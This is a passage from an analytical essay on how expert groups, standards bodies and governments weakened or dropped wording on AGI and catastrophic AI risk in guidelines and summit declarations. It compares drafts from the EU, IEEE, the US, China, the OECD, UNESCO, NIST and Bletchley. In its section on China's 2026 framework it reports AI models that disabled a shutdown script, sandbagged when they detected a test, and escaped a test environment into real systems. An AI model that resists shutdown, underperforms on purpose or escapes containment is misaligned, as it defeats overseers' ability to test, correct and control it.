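Members can also bargain, accepting a clause they dislike in return for another or proposing milder wording. The formula therefore explains why large groups struggle with contested text better than it predicts what happens to any one clause. It may not even be needed to explain what happened to the AGI passage in the EU group. If "many others" really did find the examples unrealistic, according to the final footnote, the passage might have lost a majority vote too.

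In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) compared West German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In both, member governments took part directly in central decisions, and important decisions in practice needed the consent of all of them. He argued that such arrangements systematically produce poor policies if governments bargain over their own interests instead of trying to solve a common problem, and that bargaining had prevailed in both cases.

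His most striking example was the Community's agricultural policy. Europeans paid food prices far above world levels, then paid again as taxpayers to buy, store and dispose of the surplus. The governments kept the system because each preferred it to handing over more power or breaking up the Community.

When an expert group cannot agree on a paragraph, the paragraph is left out. This gives people who want a subject omitted an advantage that doesn't depend on their numbers or their arguments. By contrast, when ministers cannot agree to change a subsidy, farmers usually go on receiving it. A rule that kept a paragraph in the public draft unless everyone agreed to remove it would similarly favor people who want the subject included.

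Scharpf's distinction also suggests a remedy. Members who treated AGI as a common problem could ask what evidence would change their minds and write it into the text, for example as a capability trigger. This should be easier for experts, who have no budgets or territory to defend, than for governments. But some experts represent organisations with something at stake, and others have defended a position in print for years.

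### Threats to leave

Unlike a veto, a threat to leave can succeed even in a group that decides by majority. Suppose 45 of 52 members would mildly prefer to keep a paragraph, and a well-known philosopher says privately that she will resign over it. Her departure would make the news and give critics a reason to dismiss the whole document. Each of the 45 may then decide that one paragraph is not worth the trouble, even though they could win a vote to keep it.

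A threat to resign is most powerful near the deadline, when the group has no time to replace the member or repair its reputation. Some members who threaten to resign will not do it, because they would lose all influence over the rest of the text. But bluffs are difficult to identify, so a cautious chair may give in to one.

Supporters of a passage can make the same threat. If both sides do, the group will look for wording that both can tolerate, and a short passage with a sceptical footnote is an obvious candidate. The EU group ended up with such a passage, but ordinary negotiation could also have produced it, and the drafts would not show whether anyone had made a threat in private.

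### What companies gain from softer text

A red line in a voluntary guideline costs a company nothing directly, but public buyers may copy it into their contracts, or legislators into law. Suppose a company earns €40 million a year from selling face recognition to police forces and thinks a red line would raise the chance of a legal ban by ten percentage points. Its expected loss is €4 million a year, enough to justify sending someone to every drafting meeting.

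This explains the removal of the red lines in 2019 fairly well, but it is a poorer explanation for the removal of the passage on long-term risks. Hardly any company in the EU group had a product that depended on AGI, artificial moral agents or conscious machines, so a paragraph about them threatened little revenue. The request for safety conditions on AGI research would have affected a few laboratories at most.

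Companies may still have disliked the passage because it made AI sound frightening, and the Center for Data Innovation did complain about alarmism at the time. But any one company has much less reason to fight over general tone than over a threat to a particular product.

Several of the world's most valuable companies now earn money from frontier models, so a duty to limit or report on developing these models would fall on existing businesses. Commercial interest is therefore a more plausible explanation for weak wording on advanced AI in a 2026 document than in a 2019 one.

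### Mandates and deadlines

Drafters may also cut a passage because it is outside their task. A ministry that asks for guidance on buying software doesn't need a chapter on superintelligence, so a group can leave it out even if no one objects to its content. The group would make the same cut if it decided by majority vote instead of consensus. If scope is the reason, the drafters should be just as ready to cut uncontroversial digressions. They also have no reason to hide the decision, and can state the document's scope on the first page and refer readers elsewhere.

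A deadline removes material that everyone might eventually have accepted. For example, a group might have ten hours of meetings left and six unfinished passages. Five would take an hour each to settle, and the most contested, on AGI, would take eight. The group could finish either the five easy passages or the AGI passage and two others. Most chairs would choose the five easy ones, so the AGI passage would be dropped without anyone vetoing it.

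Disagreement and lack of time can therefore both contribute to an omission, because disagreement uses up time and the deadline may arrive before the group agrees. The two explanations still lead to different predictions about what happens afterwards. If time was the only obstacle, the group should add the missing text once it has more time.

### What states protect

When states negotiate a text, each has to consider what it might later be obliged to do. States want to protect their sovereignty (their freedom to decide how their own police, hospitals and companies use AI), their military options, and their position in the competition to develop the technology. A duty to let outsiders inspect the most advanced models could threaten all three, while a principle of fairness poses little threat to them because each state can interpret it for itself.

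States are far apart in the negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, the United States and Russia think existing international law is enough, while Serbia and Kiribati want a total ban. The Netherlands and Germany are among a growing number of states that would outlaw some uses and strictly regulate others. TRENDS also finds that terms such as "human control" and "lethality" remain vague, which lets states with opposed views support the same phrase.

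UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018. Regan's *Autonomous Deadly Weapons* reports that in 2023 he recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to ban those that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. Regan puts the lack of consensus first among the obstacles to a treaty.

States sometimes have an interest in including these risks. A country that is behind in AI may want a text to emphasise the dangers of the most advanced systems, because any limits would apply to its rivals. But under consensus those rivals must also accept the text, so they can block that emphasis.

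### What to look for in the drafts

Each explanation suggests a pattern that someone with access to the drafts could look for, and something that would count against it.

| Explanation | Expected trace | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lone objector | Contested passages on any subject shrink when a small team's text goes to the whole group | Similar losses in groups that vote by majority |
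| A threat to leave | One passage changes suddenly and late, with no stated reason | The passage had been shrinking for months |
| Commercial interest | Wording softens where members have products to sell | Equal losses on subjects with no market |
| Mandate and audience | Drafters cut off-topic material whether or not anyone disputes it | The same body had earlier asked for the material |
| Deadlines | Unfinished but uncontroversial text goes too, and the missing text appears later | The missing text never appears |
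| State interests | Exemptions for defence and national law, and undefined terms where a duty would bind | Equal softening where no state has anything to lose |

Several of these can operate at once, and a trace can fit more than one. For example, the removal of beneficence from the EU guidelines fits a few determined objectors and a threat to leave equally well. It fits commercial interest less well, because a company would lose little by accepting a general instruction to do good.

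### The chapter that IEEE left out

Outside the EU, the best guidelines for trying these tests are those of IEEE, a professional body with more than 420,000 members, mostly engineers. IEEE published two drafts, the comments on them and the final text.

The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had eight sections, each written by a separate committee. One seven-page section covered the safety of AGI and superintelligence. Its committee warned that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous as systems grew more capable, and that it might be difficult to add safety to such systems afterwards. It also thought future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Another committee recommended meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

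The second draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2017, added five sections to the original eight. The first full edition, in 2019, omitted three of the 13, which covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked the three committees and said it had been unable to include their chapters "for timing reasons". It added that the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications once they had passed review.

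The chapter on extended reality did appear. House of Beautiful Business' *Extended Reality (XR) Ethics*, a page of resources from an event held with IEEE, lists it separately. IEEE's *Who Owns Our Second Lives* (2021), a report on virtual clones and identity, builds on it. IEEE also set up a programme to continue the chapter's work, and the programme has produced eight white papers on subjects such as education, medicine and harassment in virtual spaces. IEEE continued its work on autonomous weapons too, convening a new expert group in 2020 and publishing the group's report in 2021.

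IEEE does not appear to have published the AGI chapter in final form. Its 2023 overview of *Ethically Aligned Design* has the same 11 chapters as the 2019 edition, ten from the earlier drafts and an introduction. The initiative has since restarted as "Global Initiative 2.0", and its goals include standards for generative AI, toolkits for particular industries and a network of "AI Safety Champions". IEEE does not list an AGI chapter among them.

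The stated reason fits the extended reality chapter well, since that chapter was late and then appeared. It fits the AGI chapter less well, because that chapter had existed since 2016 and had been through two rounds of public comment. Four of the five sections first added in the second draft, including those on well-being and classical ethics, were ready for the 2019 edition, even though their committees started a year after the AGI committee.

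IEEE gave more detail about the review at the back of the 2019 edition. Reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it was consistent with IEEE's policy statements, and IEEE's need to stay neutral, and therefore credible, in areas where it might later become active. IEEE did not say whether any chapter failed on these grounds. But "timing reasons" is compatible with all of them, since a chapter that raises difficulties in review will also be late.

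The status of the text had also changed. In both drafts the committees made only "candidate recommendations", because their members were still debating the options. In 2019 these became recommendations, and the Board of Governors of IEEE's standards association endorsed the document and offered it to governments and businesses. A committee of people interested in AGI could agree fairly easily on a section for discussion, but endorsement meant that the institution would share responsibility for it. Similarly, a small team drew up the EU red lines, and the full group then softened them.

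The other explanations have less support here. IEEE's audience does not explain the omission. *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), published in IEEE's member newspaper, The Institute, listed the intended readers as educators, businesspeople, policymakers and technologists. The last two groups were the best placed to act on a chapter about AGI.

Commercial pressure is one possible reason for removing contested material. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* includes comments from a group at Intel, alongside civil-liberties organisations and dozens of students. But commenters' affiliations are a poor guide to what they asked for. A software tester at Thomson Reuters wrote that trusting industry to regulate itself "has never been wise" and wanted independent checks. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources executive, wanted an end to imagery of robots taking over because she thought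 fearmongering does not work, but she did not ask IEEE to drop the chapter.

Someone may also have threatened to leave, though the record contains no evidence of this. Dignum was on the initiative's executive committee, but so was Richard Mallah, who co-chaired the AGI committee. Their membership shows only that IEEE's leadership included people with different views of the subject.

Most likely, endorsement raised the standard, the AGI chapter did not meet it in time, and afterwards nobody at IEEE had a strong enough reason to finish it. Virtual reality had products and buyers, and autonomous weapons had an international negotiation, but AGI had neither in 2019. This explanation of why the chapter was left unfinished is an inference from what IEEE published later, and a participant's account could overturn it.

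One of the chapter's ideas did survive. The committee warned in 2016 that safety might be difficult to add to advanced systems later. IEEE's current initiative promotes "Safety by Design", under which developers would build safety into generative models from the outset. IEEE may have reached this idea independently of the chapter, but the case still shows that an institution can adopt a precaution without adopting the chapter that first recommended it.

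### Weakening a passage without cutting it

Drafters often keep a contested sentence but reduce what it commits anyone to. For example, a draft might originally include the sentence "Developers must not release an AI system that they cannot shut down."

| Method | Revised wording | Whose objection it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer verb | Developers should consider how they would shut down an AI system | People who would have to comply |
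| Attribution | Some experts consider it important that developers can shut down AI systems | People who doubt the claim |
| Footnote | The original sentence, in small type at the bottom of the page | People who fear that the subject will distract readers |
| Exemption | The original sentence, "except where national security requires it" | Governments and their suppliers |
| Later work | A future edition will address shutdown | People who want more time, or hope the subject will go away |

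The way a member wants to soften a passage is a clue to their objection. A member who believes in the danger but sells the product gains nothing from adding "some experts consider", because the duty would still apply to the company if readers took the danger seriously. A weaker verb, such as "should" in place of "must", helps that member more. A member who thinks the danger is imaginary would prefer "some experts consider" and would find "developers should consider the danger" almost as bad as "must".

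On this test, the EU group's two disputes look different. The long-term passage gained its sceptical footnote, which doubters would ask for. The passage on citizen scoring gained qualifications such as "ideally" and "especially when", which help people who would have to comply. This is weak evidence, because drafters also use these phrases from habit, but it agrees with the testimony that academics led the opposition to the long-term passage and industry led the opposition to the one on citizen scoring.

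IEEE used two of these methods in 2019. It said it might publish the three missing chapters later. On red lines, it endorsed the strong principle that some decisions should never be delegated to machines, but recommended that governments and industry identify those decisions instead of naming them itself.

A weakened sentence is easier to restore than a deleted one. Someone revising the guideline can argue for changing "should consider" to "must" without first persuading colleagues that the subject belongs in the document.

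### The comparison with climate reports

Climate science has a much longer record of official texts on uncertain, large-scale risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, publishes long reports by scientists, each with a short summary for policymakers that governments approve line by line. Many of its older projections can be compared with decades of measurements, which was not possible for forecasts about AGI in 2019.

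Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed several such comparisons in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and concluded that climate scientists had a bias towards "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

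The record is mixed, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than later occurred, while the projections in its next three reports broadly matched observed temperatures. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of another expert group. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher at the University of California, Davis, judges the predictions more favorably. She writes in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that predictions of the overall pace of warming and its effects have been broadly accurate since at least 1990. The two views are partly compatible, because temperature projections can be accurate while sea level projections are too low.

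Brysse and colleagues attribute the bias to scientists rather than governments. They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists may also fear being accused of alarmism. If this is right, cautious wording can enter a text before any government sees it.

A clearer case comes from Berlin in April 2014, where governments removed figures from the summary of a report on cutting emissions before approving it. The figures grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi (2014) discussed the case in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*. The removal is consistent with governments protecting their interests, since they could want the figures out without thinking they were wrong.

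Government review and approval can also lengthen a text, however. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared successive versions of IPCC summaries and found that they generally grew longer during this process. A longer summary doesn't necessarily make stronger claims, because exemptions and qualifiers such as "some consider" also add words.

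AI guidelines differ from IPCC summaries in three ways. The income figures stayed in the full IPCC report, but an AI guideline usually has no longer, scientific report behind it, so readers can't find a deleted passage unless a draft was published. IPCC summaries also state findings, so scientists in the room can object that a change would make a sentence false. A guideline consists mostly of recommendations, and nobody can show that "should consider" is less accurate than "must". Finally, measurements of sea level can show that a projection was too low, but no measurement can show how much space a guideline should have given to superintelligence.

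The argument about restraint may carry over better than the one about approval. The EU experts had already written in their first public draft that the scenarios might be very unlikely. They may have believed this, or they may have expected colleagues to object to anything stronger. Comparing successive drafts cannot show which is true, because a drafter who expects an objection may never write the passage down.

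## National, professional and UN guidelines compared

In both the EU group and IEEE, a small team wrote about advanced AI, and a larger body then shortened the passage or left the chapter out. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern in official documents. Researchers have surveyed many other guidelines, but texts from the United States, China, Australia, the OECD and UNESCO vary more than those surveys suggest.

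### What the surveys counted

In the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats, and he called this their most striking omission. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) cites the absence of AGI from the guidelines as one of his results.

The claim is wrong about his own sample, which included:

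- the White House report of 2016, with five paragraphs on AGI and superintelligence that mention human extinction
- the Beijing AI Principles, whose drafters asked for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence
- IEEE's first draft, with its seven-page section on the subject
- the Asilomar Principles, with their warning about AI that improves itself
- the charter of OpenAI, a short text about how the company intends to develop AGI.

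Hagendorff's counting rule does not explain the mistake, because at least five of the 21 guidelines should have counted under it. He counted an issue if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, and ignored isolated mentions unless the text was so short that it contained nothing else. The White House passage is about 450 words long. The exception for short texts covers the Beijing, Asilomar and OpenAI guidelines, none of which is longer than 766 words.

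That is about a quarter, but it is not a good estimate for guidelines in general. Hagendorff excluded documents more than five years old, texts in languages other than English, most company policies and most documents about a single country. He made exceptions for the EU, the United States and Beijing because he saw them as representing the three AI "superpowers", and he included the OECD's principles because they are supranational. Three of these four official texts mention AGI briefly, and the OECD's does not mention it.

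In the 2020 version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which covered 22 guidelines, Hagendorff still wrote that AGI was missing but now thought the omission could be justified, because AGI and machine consciousness were "purely speculative". He added that guidelines could still discuss them as grounds for prohibiting some kinds of research. He suggested that the subject was missing because most drafters had a background in computer science rather than philosophy. The Beijing text counts against this explanation, since its lead drafter, Yi Zeng, is an AI researcher.

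Hagendorff also recorded which guidelines discussed particular fields, such as health, transport or the military. Only eight of the 22 did, even though discussing a field is a much lower standard than working through a case. Just two contained any technical explanation.

A larger survey, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2022), seems at first to show the opposite, that more than half of guidelines cover long-term risk. It sorted 200 guidelines by the problems they addressed. Of these, 47% dealt with short-term problems, such as discrimination and privacy, about 2% dealt mainly with long-term ones, such as misaligned AGI, and 52% dealt with both.

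But the mixed category includes guidelines that discuss job losses, environmental damage or interference in elections, as well as those that mention existential risk. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, it combines lasting effects of existing systems with dangers from much more capable ones. The 47% is more informative, because those guidelines did not qualify as long-term even under this broad definition. The share that ignored advanced AI was therefore probably at least 47%, but the survey cannot show how much higher.

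In their own survey, Tidjon and Khomh searched 100 documents and websites for 33 keywords, including "fairness", "safety" and "controllability". None of the keywords was for catastrophic or long-term risk, so the survey doesn't show how many of the documents cover either. Both larger surveys also date from 2022 and therefore include nothing written in response to ChatGPT or the warnings of 2023.

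### The White House report of 2016

The best-known early official statement on superintelligence is in the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A subcommittee with members from 20 departments and agencies wrote the report, and the council's Committee on Technology agreed with its contents. The officials expected no AGI for "at least decades". In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called AGI very unlikely within 20 years.

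*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 US government report, describes how machines that design better machines might escape human control, with people "extinct at worst". It concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. In either case, it recommends dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

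In 2016 this was a sensible compromise that both sceptics and worried officials could accept. But the two sides need the same policies only while nobody is close to building such a system. A government that takes the fears seriously will eventually want to know who is training the most capable models and whether anyone can stop them, questions that a government has much less reason to ask if it dismisses the fears.

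The officials also wanted to be able to tell if the situation changed. Researchers they consulted suggested three signs that AGI might be approaching: systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaces several specialised ones, and progress on technical problems such as applying what a system learns in one area to another. General-purpose models have since made large advances on all three. The signs resemble capability triggers, but no policy change depended on them.

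The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from some of them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of AI that surpasses people, and it chose the extracts, so they cannot show how common each view was. They do show that the officials heard both sides:

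| Respondent | View |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of "rogue AI" misunderstand the technology |
| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms without a quantifiable risk |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Most researchers doubt superintelligence, but safety engineering urgently needs funding |
| Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI | Public money could help researchers start early on systems that learn their users' values |
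| Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom) | Four research topics are ready to fund, including systems that do not resist interruption |
| Manuel Beltran of Boeing | AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" |

The respondents' views did not depend only on where they worked. Beltran, who worked for an aircraft manufacturer, was far more worried than the main professional association of AI researchers. The association doubted superintelligence but asked for much of the same research as people who feared it. This overlap probably made the officials' compromise easier to write.

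The report also includes a case study of about five pages on self-driving vehicles and drones. In it, the officials described how the Department of Transportation was building expertise, providing test sites, and allowing more uses as evidence of safety accumulated. The department already regulated cars and aircraft, so its staff could supply the details and act on the conclusions. No agency had a similar responsibility for superintelligence.

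The final report does not show whether the officials cut a longer discussion of the subject or never wrote one.

### Two Chinese texts, three weeks apart

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May 2019, less than two months after the final EU guidelines. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release, and top universities, national research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. According to Hagendorff, China's science ministry also backed it.

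The last of the 15 principles, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research" on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The drafters did not forecast when either might arrive, describe what could go wrong or add a note about disagreement. They asked for much the same thing as the EU drafters had in December 2018, but in two sentences. Such a short request gives sceptics little to object to, but it is much less useful to researchers than the EU draft's footnotes.

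*Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019), a commentary on TechNode, a site that covers technology in China, praised the principles for acknowledging these risks but criticized them for lacking concrete steps. It called the OECD's new principles "bland" by comparison. The drafters of the Beijing text included no cases but encouraged others to write more detailed guidelines for particular fields.

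On 17 June a national expert committee on AI governance published eight principles of its own. In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2019), the committee wanted people to keep researching and anticipating risks from "increasingly advanced AI" but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The committee wrote a separate document, not a later draft of Zeng's, and nothing shows that it considered the stronger wording and rejected it. The difference in wording is therefore weaker evidence of softening than the change to the EU's red lines. "Increasingly advanced AI" may also have lasted better, because it covers powerful systems that nobody would call AGI.

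### How China's official wording grew stronger

China's current framework is easier to trace because its publishers have revised it every year. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), compares the first two editions. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. In 2025 they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and they made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern about loss of control in the second edition, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models.

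TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked on it with research institutes, specialist bodies and companies under the guidance of the national internet regulator.

In the preface, the committee no longer treats self-improvement as a remote possibility, writing that AI has already begun to show self-accelerating, recursive improvement. It says people should watch whether this exceeds their ability to predict and control it. It also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, and wants AI to remain under human control at all times.

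The committee also put reported incidents in boxes next to the general description of risks. One box covers models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. The committee named no company, but the last description fits an intrusion at the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, which the Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.

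Someone drafting a guideline in 2019 had only hypothetical examples of loss of control. By 2026 they could cite real incidents, just as they could cite Robodebt as an example of unfair benefit decisions. These incidents are far from a takeover, but they show developers what to test for.

China's interests may partly explain the stronger wording, because China has reason to stress the dangers of a rival's models. The day before the release, the minister of state security warned that American models threatened Chinese infrastructure. In the framework, the committee also complains about countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

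But the committee's criticism also applied to Chinese products. It criticised closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot update every copy. Chinese companies are the leading suppliers of open models, so a text written only to embarrass American companies would probably not have criticised open models.

### Australia's case studies

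Hagendorff's sample did not include national documents like Australia's, but *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), an international survey, covered the Australian principles. The Australian texts are useful because the government published both a long draft and a short final version.

In April 2019 researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, published a discussion paper on an AI ethics framework. They proposed eight principles and used case studies to illustrate the ethical problems, concentrating on systems already in use. After a public consultation, the government published eight voluntary principles in November, each a few sentences long and without case studies.

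Case studies returned when several companies, including Commonwealth Bank and Telstra, tested the principles and the government published accounts of what they had done. This is an example of the separate-documents compromise, but the new cases had a different purpose. The researchers could choose failures that showed why a principle was needed, while a company describing its own work has little reason to do so.

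The government also changed the verbs. In the discussion paper, the researchers wrote that people "must" be informed when an algorithm affects them and that a system "must not" result in unfair discrimination, but the government wrote "should" throughout. A change like this most benefits the companies that would have to comply, but there is also an innocent explanation, since "must" is odd in a voluntary document.

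Australia provides little evidence about why official documents drop long-term risks. The researchers had set out to write about existing AI, so the government had no substantial passage on superintelligence to cut.

### The OECD and UNESCO

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 together with six other countries, 42 governments in all. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, but the text did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

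When the governments revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is close to the shutdown duty that members of a divided group could sign for different reasons, and the governments also gave no reason for it. The duty applies only "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that a given system did not need it.

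UNESCO's Recommendation needed far more states to accept it. A group of 24 experts wrote the first version in 2020, and government representatives negotiated the text in 2021. The long-term concern in the Recommendation is that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency". This passage is about how people understand themselves and does not mention that some researchers fear extinction.

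The states accepted surprisingly strong language on present uses of AI. They agreed that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to them. UNESCO won agreement from 193 governments, including some that practise mass surveillance, whereas the EU group's 52 members could not agree on similar red lines.

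The governments could probably agree to the commitment because it constrained them so little. Nobody enforces the Recommendation, and a government can always describe its own surveillance as targeted. Many members of the EU group expected the Commission to follow their guidelines with a law, so the same wording was probably harder for them to accept.

The United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and did not have to accept the text. American objections are therefore a less likely reason why the text omits advanced AI. The experts who drafted it may not have written about the subject. The adopted text alone is not enough to tell, but comparing it with their 2020 draft would be a good test of how states treat such material, because the experts and the states had different interests.

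### One sentence from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, at the request of Congress. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. NIST looked for broad agreement but made the final decisions itself, so no contributor could veto a sentence.

NIST wrote that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. NIST did not predict when such a system might appear, and the recommendation applies equally to software that controls a chemical plant, so a sceptic can accept it without agreeing that superintelligence is coming.

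NIST's instruction is shorter and much firmer than the EU guidelines' call for "regular assessments". But NIST did not define a catastrophic risk, so a developer who thinks a model is safe can agree with the instruction and continue as before.

NIST adapts its framework to particular technologies or industries in separate "profiles". Its profile on generative AI, published in July 2024, covers the risk that AI could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as bias, privacy and false information. Drafters can therefore cover catastrophic risks and present harms in the same practical document, without a separate chapter on the distant future.

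### Which explanations fit

| Text | Who decided | Advanced AI or catastrophe | Cases | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Agencies of one government | Five paragraphs; little effect on policy | Vehicles and drones | Unclear |
| Beijing, 2019 | A small team, then endorsers | Research on AGI and superintelligence | None | Unclear |
| China's framework, 2024–26 | A standards committee guided by a regulator | Loss of control; catastrophic risks | Reported incidents in 2026 | Stronger wording in each edition |
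| Australia, 2019 | The government, after consultation | Not a subject of the draft | In the draft, later published separately | "Must" became "should" |
| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | 42 governments at first | Not named | None | Duty to allow override added in 2024 |
| UNESCO, 2021 | 193 states | Effects on human agency | None | Unclear |
| NIST, 2023 | One agency, after consultation | Stop if catastrophic risks are present | In separate profiles | Profile on generative AI added in 2024 |

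The clearest pattern is that a small team, a standards committee and a single agency wrote the most direct requests for action on advanced AI or catastrophe, while the two texts that needed the consent of many governments do not name AGI or extinction. One would expect this if each additional party could object.

The White House report fits less well, because 20 agencies took part and its passage on superintelligence is still the longest of the seven. But those agencies served one president, who could settle their disputes. They were also agreeing that superintelligence should have little effect on policy, which is easier than agreeing on a duty.

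Seven texts are too few to establish the pattern firmly, especially since the organizations that wrote them had different tasks. NIST was writing about risk, so it had to address the most severe risks. UNESCO was writing about human rights, culture and education as well as safety. Some of the difference between their texts is probably due to these mandates and would have remained even if UNESCO had decided by majority.

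The evidence on commercial interest is mixed. Australia's change of verbs would have suited companies, but nothing shows that they caused it. NIST consulted hundreds of organisations, including companies, and still published a sentence telling developers to stop. State interests explain the OECD's caution reasonably well, but in China they may have favoured more attention to the danger. The final texts give no sign of threats to resign or missed deadlines, but such texts would rarely show them.

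Revision seems to matter more than any of the six explanations implies. The OECD governments and the Chinese committee both strengthened their wording on control when they revised their texts, after AI had advanced and, in China's case, after the first incidents. The EU expert group had finished its work by 2020 and never had the chance to revise it. An omission from a first edition is much less serious if its writers expect to revise it.

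Revising a text can also weaken it, and officials do not always drop the catastrophic risks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration targeted present harms instead, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The administration needed no consensus for either decision.

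## Summit declarations and binding rules compared

The OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation both needed the consent of many governments, and neither mentions AGI or extinction. If the need for consent explains these omissions, declarations from international AI summits should omit such subjects too. Governments have signed a series of them since November 2023, and journalists have obtained several of the drafts.

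Unlike a consensus resolution of the UN General Assembly, a summit declaration gives no single government a veto, because the others can publish it without that government's signature. The host still has to decide whether keeping a clause is worth losing a signature. Losing the United States or China, whose companies build most of the leading models, weakens a declaration more than losing a country with no such companies.

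### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to state that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, did so. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted passages from a draft of 16 October. The final text is in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

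| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "Significant, even catastrophic" | "Serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | The models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Their "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control | The most significant risks of frontier AI | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| How people might lose control | AI systems may seek more influence and reduce human control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
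| Developers with special responsibility | Those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Those with "potentially harmful" systems |

The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the quoted parts of the draft and nowhere in the final text, but the negotiators kept "catastrophic", which is more alarming. They made a bigger change to the passage on control. The draft described AI systems that try to gain influence at people's expense. The final phrase, "alignment with human intent", could refer either to a machine with its own goals or to an ordinary design fault. Dignum, who thinks no machine has such goals, could accept the second reading.

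Someone who doubted the danger would have asked for this change. A government worried about new obligations would have gained little from it, because neither version created any. Milligan and Deutsch wrote their article before the text was final, so it does not show who asked for the change.

Signing required very little of governments. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and each could classify risks according to its national circumstances. They also called bias, privacy and fairness critically important, so no government had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks.

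The UK government's control of the first draft, as host, probably also helped keep "catastrophic" in the text. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, nine days after the leaked version. Anyone who wanted to remove the word had to persuade the government that had organised the summit around that danger. The UK government listed a shared understanding of frontier risks as its first objective in its statement as chair.

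Britain also published summaries of the summit's roundtable discussions in its role as chair, not as statements of government policy. This let it put the discussions on record without negotiating every sentence with the other governments.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced a declaration by leaders and a separate statement by ministers. Both are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

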